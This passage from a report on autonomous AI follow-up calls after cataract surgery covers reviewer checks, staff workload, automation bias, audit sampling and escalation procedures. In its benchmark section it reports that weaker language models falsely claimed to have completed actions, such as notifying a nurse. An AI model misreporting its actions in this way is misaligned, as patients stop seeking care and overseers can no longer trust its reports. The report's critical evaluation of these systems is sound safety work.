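Ufonia also checks some calls before the outcome reaches the hospital. Higham and colleagues describe the reviewers as people trained in each pathway's intents. Checking a call takes much less time than a clinician would need to make one, and the company uses undisclosed methods to pick out calls that may be urgent. During the evaluation at Oxford and Buckinghamshire, the reviewers checked at least 10% of calls.

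These checks give the company the evidence about how the product performs after sale that its certification as a medical device requires. A supplier that sees calls from many hospitals can also notice a fault that is too rare for one hospital to spot.

Ufonia's checks do not replace the hospital's review. If Ufonia checks only the required minimum, nine calls in ten reach the hospital unchecked. A reviewer trained in intents can judge whether Dora understood the patient, but deciding whether the patient needs care requires clinical judgment and may require the medical record. As the supplier, Ufonia also has a commercial interest in a low flag rate, even if its reviewers are scrupulous.

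A supplier's reviewer can also introduce an error, as happened with the Oxford patient who had a retained lens fragment. The patient told Dora that the eye was white and painless and that vision was good, then asked about sensitivity to light. Dora flagged the call, but Ufonia's reviewer changed the outcome to cleared. Clinicians at Oxford read every call summary, so one of them presumably read this one and let the clearance stand. The clinician would have had little reason to object to a report of a white, painless eye with good vision and "no concerns". The patient later developed new symptoms and went to the hospital.

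Ufonia responded by retraining its reviewers and planning to add automated checks. A simpler protection would be to send the hospital both the software's original outcome and any change a reviewer made. Clinicians could then treat any outcome changed from flagged to cleared as still flagged.

### The workload for 1,000 completed calls

How much staff time software saves depends heavily on the form of review. In the Dutch results from one week after surgery, Dora flagged 51 of 87 patients (58.6%). At that rate, 1,000 completed calls would produce 586 flagged patients and 414 cleared ones.

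The example also needs a duration for each of three tasks. Listening to a call takes 7 minutes 25 seconds, the average call length in the British trial. Phoning a flagged patient takes 10 minutes, the figure Meinert and colleagues use in their cost analysis. Reading a report is assumed to take two minutes, because none of the Dora studies gives a measured time. The audit covers 10% of the cleared calls, or 41 recordings.

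| Form of review | Hours spent checking | Hours spent phoning flagged patients | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live supervision | 123.6 | 97.7 | 221.3 |
| Full review | 33.3 | 97.7 | 131.0 |
| Flag-only review | 19.5 | 97.7 | 117.2 |
| Flag-only review with a 10% audit | 24.6 | 97.7 | 122.3 |
| No software: a nurse phones everyone | 0 | 166.7 | 166.7 |

Live supervision takes more staff time than using no software. The other forms of review save 36 to 50 hours of staff time, or 21% to 30%. Most of the remaining work is phoning flagged patients, so a hospital would save more time by reducing false alarms than by reading fewer reports.

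Switching from full to flag-only review saves only 13.8 hours per 1,000 calls, or 50 seconds per call. The saving grows if reports take longer to read, but full review then becomes hard to justify. If each report took a little over four minutes to read, full review plus the callbacks would take as long as a nurse phoning all 1,000 patients. Reports therefore need to be short, but including transcripts to help clinicians catch misheard answers would make them longer.

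The Dutch flag rate is high, partly because patients one week after surgery still have symptoms that fade later. At Oxford and Buckinghamshire, where Dora called after three weeks, it flagged 37% of completed calls. At that rate, full review would take about 95 hours per 1,000 calls, 43% less than having a nurse phone everyone. These totals exclude incomplete calls, which create more work.

The cost analysis in the British trial counts callbacks for 55 Imperial patients (45 flagged and 10 with incomplete calls) and face-to-face visits for 11, but no staff time for reading reports on the 37 whom Dora cleared. In effect, the published saving of £35.18 per patient assumes flag-only review. Adding two minutes of a nurse's time for each cleared patient, at the paper's rate of £62 an hour, would reduce the saving by only about 83 pence per patient. The analysis also leaves out what the hospital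 pays for Dora.

### The claim that software handles 70% of cases

A promotional profile of Ufonia by SBRI Healthcare claims that in cataract follow-up Dora "autonomously manages up to 70% of cases". The nearest published figures are the shares of completed calls that Dora cleared:

| Study | Cleared |
| --- | --- |
| Wanten and colleagues, week 1, patients who also had a clinician's phone call | 41% |
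| Wanten and colleagues, week 4 | 55% |
| Meinert and colleagues | 60% |
| Higham and colleagues, Buckinghamshire | 60% |
| Higham and colleagues, Oxford | 68% |

"Up to 70%" is therefore close to the best result, and a manager should not base plans on it. The figure also covers only completed calls. Dora cleared 49% of all the patients listed at Oxford.

The word "manages" is a bigger problem than the number, because although Dora conducted the conversations on its own at Oxford and Buckinghamshire, clinicians read every report and decided what happened next. If a hospital takes the claim literally and stops reading the reports on 700 of every 1,000 patients, it is running a service that Higham and colleagues did not evaluate.

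### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Discharging a wrongly cleared patient is usually an omission error, which is harder to notice because the screen shows no alert.

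The clearest measurements come from an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. They believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

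| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists went from being right four times in five to less than half the time. They could see the mammogram themselves and could have ignored the suggestion. A clinician who reads Dora's summary has only the software's account of the conversation, and so has less evidence for questioning it.

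The figures don't transfer directly to a clinic. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas a listening clinician disagreed with fewer than 4% of the clearances in the Dora studies. With a lower error rate, each clearance deserves more trust, but a clinician who has read 200 correct ones in a row may stop checking closely.

More recent experiments use language models and written cases. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o. According to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one group could see recommendations that included errors, and the other only error-free ones. All the physicians had AI training and could choose whether to consult the model. The review for psychologists cites a randomised trial of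 this kind as finding significant automation bias.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested a remedy. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians each worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians in the treatment group received a general warning that stated ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green signal, averaged from the judgements of three other language models. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

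That result is encouraging, though the true benefit could be very small, and the trial can't show which half of the warning helped. For phone calls, the signal for each case seems more useful because it directs attention to a few doubtful reports among many sound ones. But it wouldn't catch an answer that was already wrong in the transcript.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people defer to software more often when its output is harder to verify. In a simulation it describes with 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice left the professionals less accurate than they were without any. The tenfold increase is probably in the odds, since a probability can't exceed 100%. The software's explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in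 a wrong answer. Giving reviewers a summary with a persuasive reason for clearing the patient could therefore be worse than giving them the patient's own words with a link to that part of the recording.

Some evidence suggests a larger role for the doctor's own judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared information before patients saw a specialist. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's assessments from those of physicians who worked without them, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. If the physicians had copied the assessments, their notes should have looked different. However, these physicians then saw the patients themselves, which a clinician reading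 a cleared report normally doesn't do. The trial is therefore better evidence about callbacks to flagged patients than about review of cleared ones.

Physicians may still rely too much on AI when they can see or hear the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation in which software made suggestions while the physician questioned the patient, also reports a sign of overreliance.

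None of these experiments tested people reading reports of autonomous calls, but they suggest that a hospital shouldn't count full review as a second independent judgement. The hospital could make the review more independent by showing clinicians the patient's answers first, and the software's outcome only after they have recorded their own. This would copy the blinding in the Dora trials and add a few seconds per report.

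### The case for ending review of cleared calls

A hospital might reasonably want to stop reading cleared reports if the work is tedious and rarely changes anything. The argument for stopping is that cleared patients almost never need a clinician, reading the reports catches few of those who do, the time would be better spent elsewhere, and patients can still call the clinic if something goes wrong.

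The main evidence that cleared patients rarely need a clinician is the 99.5% figure from the record search at Oxford and Buckinghamshire. But clinicians had read every report before discharging those patients. If they noticed a mistake and phoned the patient, the outcome might have been better than if they had relied on the software alone. The figure therefore doesn't show that outcomes would be as good without full review.

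The claim that reading the summaries finds few mistakes is more persuasive. All four cleared patients whose care changed within two weeks were at Oxford, where clinicians read the summaries. When Higham and colleagues listened to the recordings afterwards, they found that all the patients with unexpected changes had told Dora that their vision was good. Reading the summaries could not have revealed an inflamed eye that felt normal, or an answer that the software had misheard. But the count of four excludes any mistakes that the clinicians caught, and Higham and colleagues don't report how often a clinician overruled a clearance.

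The 13.8 hours per 1,000 calls would be enough to phone about 83 more patients for 10 minutes each, and a clinic with a long queue of flagged patients might well prefer to use the time that way. But some of that time can't be freed, because someone has to open the report anyway to discharge the patient or arrange surgery on the second eye. A hospital could automate those steps too, but the software would then be acting on its recommendations instead of only making them.

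Finally, the argument relies on patients seeking help themselves. Dora tells them to do so if they have concerns, and the two Oxford patients who came to eye casualty with problems came promptly. Most patients whose eye becomes painful will probably do the same, but some may delay because a call from the hospital has just reassured them, and patients whose problem causes no symptoms have no reason to ring. The eye clinic also has to answer the phone when patients call.

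The argument holds against a quick look at a summary that already includes the verdict. Such a review probably catches little and may give a hospital false confidence. But the argument doesn't rule out checking cleared patients in other ways. The 13.8 hours would be enough to listen to 111 complete recordings, more than a quarter of the 414 cleared calls, and a listener can catch a misheard symptom.

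Before choosing, a hospital could keep full review for the first 1,000 calls and record every case in which a clinician overruled a clearance, along with what happened to the patient. This would supply the missing figure with little extra work. If clinicians overruled 10 clearances and three of those patients needed treatment, reading the reports would clearly be worthwhile. If they overruled none, the hospital would have a much better reason to spend that time listening to calls instead, although it should first check that the clinicians were reading the reports properly. It could do this by mixing a few invented reports with obvious mistakes in among the real ones.

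### How many cleared calls an audit must include

An audit of cleared calls looks for misses, which here means cleared patients whom a clinician listening to the recording would have flagged. Suppose that the true miss rate is 1%. A random sample of $n$ calls contains no misses with probability $0.99^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the hospital needs

$$1 - 0.99^n \geq 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

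so it has to check 299 cleared calls. At the Dutch flag rate, it takes about 720 completed calls to produce that many. Listening to them takes 37 hours. The sample needed for other miss rates is:

| True miss rate | Cleared calls to check | Hours of listening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 7 |
| 2% | 149 | 18 |
| 1% | 299 | 37 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 74 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 370 |

Checking a fixed share of calls can give false reassurance. A 10% audit of the 414 cleared calls covers 41 of them. If the miss rate is 1%, that audit has only a 34% chance of finding any miss. A small hospital should therefore combine its audit samples over several months instead of judging each month separately, and start a new sample whenever the supplier changes the software.

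If a sample of 299 contains no misses, the hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. Finding one miss doesn't show that the rate is as high as 1%, because even at a true rate of 0.1%, a sample that size would contain at least one miss about a quarter of the time. At a true rate of 1%, the hospital should expect about three misses, and the probability of seven or more is about 3%. It helps to decide before the audit how many misses would lead the hospital to bring back full review.

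One percent is also a stricter target than Dora met in the trials. In Britain, the ophthalmologists who listened to the calls disagreed with 4 of Dora's 117 clearances, or 3.4%. At that rate, a hospital that checked 299 cleared calls would find about 10 misses. Most might be harmless, like all four in the British trial, so the audit needs a second step in which a clinician phones those patients and records whether they needed anything.

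The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every miss. If automation bias or tiredness makes auditors overlook half of them, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the hospital needs 598 calls instead of 299. The hospital should therefore mix some flagged calls in with the cleared ones, so that auditors don't know which patients the software cleared.

Hospitals could find more misses per hour by reviewing suspicious calls, such as those where Dora repeated a question and got a different answer. Both Dutch floaters calls would have qualified. But the miss rate among suspicious calls is a poor guide to the rate among all cleared calls, so a hospital that wants to know both rates should keep a random sample and check the suspicious calls separately. It can check the suspicious calls before discharging the patients, while there is still time to phone them.

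## When a clinician steps in, and what happens to patients who are not reached

Spotting a worrying call does the patient no good until someone contacts them. Escalation means passing a patient from the software to a named human role within a set time. It has four parts:

- a trigger, which is something the patient says or something that goes wrong on the call
- a receiving role, such as the on-call eye nurse, with a person on duty in it
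- a time limit for that person to reach the patient
- confirmation, meaning a record that the person actually spoke to the patient

Escalation requires someone to act on the software's flag. If the software flags a patient on Tuesday and nobody opens the report until Thursday, no escalation has happened in those two days. According to Wanten and colleagues, the Dutch version of Dora gives either "no review recommended" or "clinician review recommended", and neither recommendation comes with a deadline. Ufonia's reviewers in Britain identify some calls that may be urgent, but the hospital still has to assign someone to respond, set a time limit and confirm the response.

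### What should trigger an escalation

The table shows how an eye clinic might set up its triggers. The roles and times are examples, and the clinic's own doctors would have to choose the real ones.

| Trigger | Example | Who takes over | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency symptom | Sudden loss of vision | On-call eye doctor | Immediately |
| Significant symptom | Redness that has spread | Eye clinic nurse | Same day |
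| Question the software can't answer | "Can I fly next week?" | Eye clinic nurse | Two working days |
| Distress or a safeguarding concern (a sign of abuse or neglect) | The patient is crying, or afraid of someone at home | Nurse, then the safeguarding lead | Immediately |
| Request for a human | "Can I talk to someone?" | Clinic phone line | Immediately in working hours |
| Repeated misunderstanding | The patient has to repeat several answers | Staff member who can ask the same questions | Same day |
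| Failed identity check | The date of birth doesn't match | Administrator | Next working day |

Most of these triggers concern the conversation rather than the eye, and they are the ones software can most easily mishandle. Some of the best evidence comes from GP surgeries in South Yorkshire, where a system called Emma answers the phone. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patient watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, found that each surgery can choose how many times a caller must ask for a human, or leave the number at the supplier's default. QuantumLoopAI, which makes Emma, says that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Both statements can be true, because callers may be able to ask at any time but still have to ask more than once.

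Some clinicians told Healthwatch Doncaster that patients should only have to ask for a human once. That seems right for a symptom call, because a patient who asks is probably worried or struggling with the software, and continuing the automated call won't help with either.

The system should count misunderstandings across the whole call. Dora allows two further attempts at an unclear answer, but a patient who has to repeat five different answers once each never reaches that limit. The count should also carry over from one call to the next. One patient told Healthwatch Doncaster that Emma had failed to understand her answers on four separate calls. NR Times' *Stroke survivor ‘upset and frustrated’ that AI receptionist couldn’t understand her* describes a woman who had to repeat her name before the call cut off, and who has since moved to another surgery.

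Trying to clear up a misunderstanding can make things worse. When Emma can't make out a word, it may ask the caller to spell it in the "M for Mike" style. This guards against misheard medicine names, but few people know the phonetic alphabet or can spell their medicines. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that the burden falls mostly on people with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English. A person should take over before the patient has to spell anything twice.

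An identity check may fail because the number is wrong, a relative answers the phone, or the patient suspects a scam. The software can't discuss anyone's care in these cases, so it never asks about symptoms. Staff should therefore treat the patient's symptoms as unchecked and give the patient a phone number they can verify on the hospital's website.

The software also needs to act on a trigger as soon as it occurs rather than when the call ends. If a patient mentions sudden loss of vision and the line then drops, the hospital should respond to the symptom as it would after a completed call.

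### Live transfer and callbacks

In a live transfer, the software connects the patient to a person during the same call. In a same-day callback, a staff member rings the patient later that day. A routine callback comes within a few working days.

Live transfer is the fastest option, but only if someone picks up. A patient who hears the phone ring unanswered may hang up, even though the transfer is logged as successful. Polaris, the American system that checks appointment bookings against the hospital's diary, can also transfer calls. Mukherjee and colleagues describe checks before and after each such action. The check after a transfer should confirm that someone answered and that the patient was still on the line. If nobody answers within a minute or so, the software can return to the patient and arrange a callback.

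The software should tell a patient who is waiting for a callback when to expect it, what number to ring if that time passes, and which symptoms mean they should go straight to emergency care. "Someone will be in touch" is a poor message because the patient doesn't know when to start worrying that nobody has rung. For a routine callback, the software should also say plainly that the patient should not wait for the call if the eye gets worse.

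On safeguarding calls, neither the software nor a text message should state the reason for the callback, because the person the patient fears may be listening or may read the text.

### Flashing lights on a Friday evening

Suppose the software phones a woman at 6:10 on a Friday evening, three weeks after her operation. At 6:14 she says she has seen flashing lights at the edge of her vision and many new floaters since lunchtime. She can still see well and has noticed no shadow.

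These symptoms can mean that the gel inside the eye has pulled on the retina and torn it. Fluid can pass through a tear and lift the retina off the back of the eye. An ophthalmologist can often seal a tear with a laser before that happens, but a detached retina usually needs surgery and can leave the patient with some loss of sight. The example assumes that the hospital's ophthalmologists want patients with these symptoms examined within 24 hours, or immediately if they report a shadow or loss of vision.

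| Time | Reports read on weekdays only | On-call eye service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 6:14 pm | Software records the symptoms and continues with its questions | Software asks about a shadow or loss of vision, and drops the routine questions |
| Friday 6:16 pm | Still asking questions | Software tries a live transfer, but the nurse is busy |
| Friday 6:18 pm | Software says that the clinic will be in touch | Software promises a call by 7 pm and gives an emergency number |
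| Friday 6:40 pm | Report waits in an inbox | Nurse phones and arranges an examination |
| Saturday 9:30 am | Report waits in an inbox | Ophthalmologist examines the eye |
| Saturday 6:14 pm | The 24 hours run out | |
| Monday 9:00 am | Nurse opens the report | |

In the weekday-only arrangement, the software correctly interprets what the patient says and flags her, but nearly 63 hours pass before anyone reads the flag. She may spend that time waiting because the hospital told her it would call.

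The on-call arrangement can fail as well. If the patient doesn't answer at 6:40, the nurse has to try again, then try her emergency contact, and pass the case to the on-call doctor if neither answers by 7 pm. The patient may also agree to come on Saturday and not turn up, so someone at the Saturday clinic needs to know that she is coming and what to do if she doesn't. The escalation stays open until the nurse has spoken to her, and the clinical problem remains unresolved until an ophthalmologist has examined the eye.

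A simpler solution for a hospital without a weekend eye service is to make no symptom calls on Friday evenings. The hospital chooses when the software phones patients, so it could finish by Friday noon and leave the afternoon for callbacks. Some patients who work would be harder to reach, but the median age of 77 at Oxford and Buckinghamshire suggests that they are a minority. Redials need the same cut-off, or a call planned for noon may happen in the evening.

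### Patients who do not answer or do not finish

If a patient doesn't answer, the hospital learns nothing about their condition. According to NHS England, the software used in Leicester called again after 10 minutes, making up to three attempts on the patient's landline, mobile or both. Patients also got a text message with the date and time of the call. Some feared a scam, so the trust announced the calls on its website.

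The texts and the announcement are good ideas, but the redial rule is weaker than it looks. If each attempt had an independent probability $p$ of reaching the patient, three attempts would reach

$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

With $p = 0.5$, three independent attempts would reach 87.5% of patients. But attempts 10 minutes apart aren't independent, because someone who is at work or on a bus at 2:00 is probably still there at 2:20. Three attempts on different days and at different times would come closer to that figure at almost no extra cost, though they would not help if the number is wrong.

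For 1,000 patients, the completion rates in Leicester and in the Ontario study by Hatamnejad and colleagues work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 patients | Leicester | Ontario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the call | 660 | 494 |
| Did not answer | not given separately | 166 |
| Answered but did not finish | not given separately | 340 |
| Need another route | 340 | 506 |

Phoning everyone in the bottom row for 10 minutes each would take staff about 57 hours in Leicester and 84 in Ontario. The two are only loosely comparable, because the Leicester calls were to check a waiting list and the Ontario calls were to check patients' eyes a week after surgery. Still, a hospital that plans only for flagged patients could have too few staff for a third to a half of the patients on its list.

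The Ontario patients had a visit booked for the next day, so a failed call did them no harm. If a hospital replaces the visit with a call and the call fails, nobody has asked about the patient's eye since surgery, and the hospital has no other appointment booked for checking it.

Staff should first follow up patients who answered but didn't finish the call, particularly those who had mentioned a symptom, and could ring them the same day. For patients who never answered, staff can check the number against other records, try at a different time, and then send a letter with an appointment. A named person should decide when to stop trying. Waiting-list patients who don't answer should stay on the list, because not answering is even weaker evidence than a recorded "no" that they no longer want their place.

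Staff also need a way to notice patients who are missing from the results. Each day, the number of patients on the call list should equal the total recorded as cleared, flagged or incomplete. Any shortfall is the number of patients with no recorded outcome, including any the software didn't phone because it was down. In a live service, someone would have to find the patients behind a gap like the one between NHS England's two Leicester totals.

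### How hospitals lose patients between steps

Hospitals lost track of patients in this way long before software made calls to them. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated risks to patients in the English NHS, traced one case in detail in *Outpatient appointments intended but not booked after inpatient stays*.

Pauline was 54 when her family doctor referred her with suspected cancer of the womb in April 2018. She missed a clinic appointment in May, and a hospital doctor took her off the cancer pathway, although the trust's policy was to offer such patients another appointment. In June she spent a week in hospital with an infection. The doctors planned to see her at the first available appointment, but nobody booked it. She was in hospital again in August, and the plan was a clinic visit in six to eight weeks, but nobody booked that either. She died the following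 February of complex health problems.

HSIB did not examine Pauline's clinical care, so it can't show that either appointment would have saved her. The trust also argued that she already had gynaecology appointments and didn't need more. HSIB replied that these were nurse-led checks before a procedure, and that she was supposed to discuss her further treatment with a consultant. The trust's argument has some merit, since Pauline missed or cancelled several of the appointments she did have. But it doesn't explain why two written plans weren't carried out and nobody noticed.

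The discharge summaries made mistakes easy to make. In June, the summary spread the follow-up instructions over three pages, and the first page omitted the instruction to book the first available appointment. In August, the summary listed both the hospital and the family doctor as responsible for booking the appointment. Staff at the doctor's practice couldn't use the hospital's booking system and assumed the hospital would book it.

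When a ward clerk couldn't find a free slot, the clerk was supposed to ask the service manager. This procedure specified when to escalate and to whom, but included no time limit or confirmation. Nobody tracked whether the manager had replied, and HSIB heard that some clerks might "just leave it". One clerk said that a missing appointment was only discovered if the patient rang up: "So the 'safety net' is the patient." Staff who learned of a missing appointment would book it but not report it, so the hospital couldn't tell how often appointments went unbooked.

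Eye clinics have the same problem. HSIB cites a review of 145,234 episodes of eye care in which patients were lost to follow-up. Administrative processes accounted for 55% of these episodes. Of the patients who were seriously harmed, 75% had no appointment booked even though a clinician had clearly planned one.

An autonomous call adds steps to this chain. The report has to arrive, someone has to read it, someone has to phone, the patient has to answer, someone has to book an appointment, and the patient has to attend. If each of these six steps works 98% of the time, the share of patients who get through all of them is

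$$0.98^6 = 89\%$$

The software could have perfect sensitivity, and 11 of every 100 flagged patients who needed an examination would still not get one.

Hospitals already have a way to prevent this for patients with suspected cancer. National guidance calls for a tracking list that shows each patient's next step and its deadline. Booking clerks go through the unbooked patients every day and pass unresolved cases to a manager. This takes a lot of staff time, so HSIB recommended that hospitals automate it where they can. It found one trust whose computer system already tracked every outpatient. Patients whose calls were flagged or incomplete could go on a similar list. They should come off it only when a member of staff records having spoken to them, and anyone who needs an examination should stay on it until they have had one.

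### Patients who gave up on AI receptionists

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that British patients were giving up on AI receptionists. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a patient who hung up and didn't bother to book an appointment. The quotation comes from the Guardian, and other details come from the BBC. Both outlets got their material from Healthwatch Rotherham, a watchdog that had received patients' complaints about the AI receptionist Emma. The Next Web quotes the same watchdog and the same patient, so the coverage relies on far fewer sources than the number of articles suggests.

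Those complaints are about family doctors' surgeries, where patients phone to ask for an appointment. They show that some people gave up, but Landymore doesn't say how many. QuantumLoopAI told The Next Web that more than 90% of patients report an improvement. The company's figure would be too high if people who hung up were never asked.

Healthwatch Doncaster's own enquiries across South Yorkshire found very mixed results. Two surgeries had turned their systems off because patients couldn't manage them. A third, in Barnsley, had a miserable start, but its manager said after six months that she would do it again. Plenty of patients, especially younger ones, preferred the software to queueing on the phone. Healthwatch Doncaster warns that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong.

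The most useful case for a hospital is that of a woman in serious pain who needed to be seen that day. The surgery's app had offered her an appointment a week away, so she rang. The system kept repeating itself and couldn't understand her. She ended up in tears, was told to go to A&E, and hung up, and the surgery counted her call as answered.

By that measure, the Ontario calls would look successful because 83% of patients answered, but only 49% finished. The woman's case also shows that a call can end with a patient being sent to emergency care but no escalation. No person took over, and nobody checked whether she went.

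A hospital that makes the calls has an important advantage over these surgeries because it has a name and number for everyone who didn't finish, while a surgery may not know who hung up or why they rang. The hospital can also borrow the surgeries' best remedy, a list of phone numbers whose calls always go to a human. After one failed call, it could mark the patient's record so that staff make all later calls. The surgeries' mistakes are worth avoiding, though. Many patients didn't know the list existed, and some surgeries accepted requests to join it only by email or online form.

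Patients who give up on the phone call can also create work elsewhere. At one surgery, patients who couldn't use Emma queued outside before 8 am and took the same-day appointments while others were still answering the software's questions. A hospital should therefore count extra calls to the clinic and visits to eye casualty when calculating how much time the software has saved.

### Do language models escalate when they should?

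Recent tests suggest that the best language models usually detect when a patient needs more than an administrative answer, and that weaker ones often don't. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models on 1,200 primary care scenarios. Each model talked with a simulated patient and could use 15 tools, for example to book an appointment or start a remote consultation. A panel of language models scored the conversations against 102 criteria. Clinicians also scored some of the conversations, and 79% to 93% of their scores were within one step of the panel's.

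Pass rates on triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. A common failure was carrying out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. In a hospital, for example, a patient might ask on a reminder call to postpone surgery because the eye has become painful, and the model might change the date without addressing the pain.

The weakest models also generated false reports of completed actions. This is particularly dangerous in escalation, because a patient who is told that a nurse has been notified will stop trying to reach one. Confirmation should therefore come from the nurse's record, never from the software's output. The strongest models failed the safety and workflow checks in only 1% to 3% of cases, but some failures were serious, such as leaving out crisis resources in an emergency.

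These figures don't translate directly into missed escalations on the phone. The patients were simulated, and a triage score covers more than the decision to involve a human. All 10 models ran in the same basic set-up, so a product with extra checks might do better, while a poor connection or a patient who plays down the pain might worsen results. Vatanparvar and colleagues work for Amazon, which sells phone agents to hospitals, but they have released the test so that others can repeat it.

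Hippocratic AI reports a 0.07% error rate for Polaris on escalation decisions, compared with 15.0% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now a weak competitor. Like overall accuracy, a single error rate can also make software that never escalates look good, because few calls need a human. A hospital should ask a supplier for separate figures for missed and unnecessary escalations, with the number of calls behind each.

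### The cost of escalating too often

Needless escalations take staff time away from the real ones. Among the Dutch patients who also had a clinician's call a week after surgery, Dora flagged 51, of whom only one needed action. Phoning all 51 for 10 minutes each would take eight and a half hours. At the £62 an hour that the British trial used for a nurse, finding that one patient would cost about £530. Whether that is good value depends on whether the call saves the patient's sight or only changes their eye drops. Because the estimate rests on one patient, the true cost could be several times higher or lower.

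Delay may be the bigger problem. If the software makes 40 calls in a morning and flags patients at the Dutch rate, the clinic has 23 callbacks to make, which is nearly four hours' work for one nurse. If the nurse phones patients in random order, an urgent patient waits almost two hours on average. If the software ranks patients with new floaters above those with questions about flying, the urgent patient can be called first.

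Sorting calls depends on triggers that are specific enough. The percentages that Wanten and colleagues report imply that the clinician who listened to the calls heard 24 of 100 patients mention flashing lights a week after surgery. A rule that sent every mention to the on-call doctor would interrupt the doctor on about a quarter of calls, almost always unnecessarily. The Friday patient is different because her flashing lights began that day and came with new floaters. Asking when the lights started and whether anything else has changed would distinguish her from most of the others. If the answers are unclear, the software should still treat the case as urgent.

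Other needless callbacks are for routine questions rather than symptoms, such as when patients can fly or swim. If many patients ask the same question, the clinic can approve a standard answer and add it to the software. That would shorten the callback queue without making the software less likely to refer a patient with a painful eye to a clinician.

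## What the written operating procedure has to cover

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a set of written instructions for a recurring task. It specifies who does each step, by when, and what they do if it fails. For autonomous calls, the procedure starts before the software dials anyone and ends when staff close the patient's case. The software handles only the steps in between, so most of the procedure covers clerks, nurses and files.

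Hospitals hold other documents about the same calls, and it's easy to assume that one of them does this job:

| Document | What it sets out | Example for a cataract follow-up call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical guideline | The care that patients with a condition should get | Examine a patient with new floaters and flashing lights within 24 hours |
| Supplier's manual | How to operate the product | Which columns the call list needs |
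| Data-protection assessment | Which personal data go where, and the privacy risks | The patient's date of birth goes to Ufonia for the identity check |
| SOP | Who does what, when, and what happens if it fails | The clinic coordinator sends the list by noon, or the deputy does if the coordinator is away |

A hospital can have the first three and still lose track of patients on the day the coordinator is ill. The checklist in Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Infoflex Web Data Protection Impact Assessment*, which concerns a different system, requires staff to complete an SOP for managing user accounts before the project goes live, as a separate task from the assessment.

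South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Emergency Crew Advice Line ECAL Procedure* (2024) is a good model for a written procedure, though it deals with callbacks between staff. An ambulance crew that wants advice radios the dispatcher and gives the type of clinician they want, the urgency, a brief reason and a phone number. An eye clinic could attach the same four details to every flagged patient.

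No hospital appears to have published its standard operating procedure (SOP) for autonomous calls, so the sequence below is a reconstruction from data-protection assessments, patient leaflets and trial documents. Those sources rarely specify who does each task, so most of the roles are suggestions. SOPs probably do exist, because Buckinghamshire, Oxfordshire and Berkshire West ICB planned to train Ufonia's staff in the "standard operating procedures" for its referral service.

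### Building the call list

The clinic coordinator, the administrator who runs the list, first selects the patients who meet the hospital's eligibility rules. The coordinator then checks national records for deaths and compares phone numbers. Leicester had not yet made these two checks routine.

The check for deaths has to be recent. Suppose 4% of the patients on a list die within a year. If the coordinator draws up a list of 1,000 patients three weeks before the calls, two or three of them will have died by the day of the calls. A widow may then answer a call asking for her husband. Repeating the check on the morning of the calls would prevent most of these cases.

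The ICB's assessment lists the fields its service sends to the software and why it sends each one. The last column below is an inference.

| Field | Use | If it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title and name | Greeting, identity check | The patient suspects a scam |
| Date of birth | Identity check | The right patient fails the check |
| NHS number | Retrieving and matching data | The report may go into someone else's record |
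| Phone number | Making the call | A stranger answers |
| Specialty or condition | Choosing the conversation | The software asks a hip patient about floaters |

A follow-up call also needs the operation date and the eye the surgeon treated. The Beijing system that Bian and colleagues describe used the discharge date and the diagnosis for a similar purpose.

Small formatting errors also cause problems. Ufonia's staff remove stray text from phone numbers, such as the word "Preferred" after the last digit. Spreadsheets often drop the zero at the start of a phone number, and some treat 3/4/1948 as 4 March, so a patient born on 3 April fails the identity check despite giving the right date.

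### Transferring the list and the results

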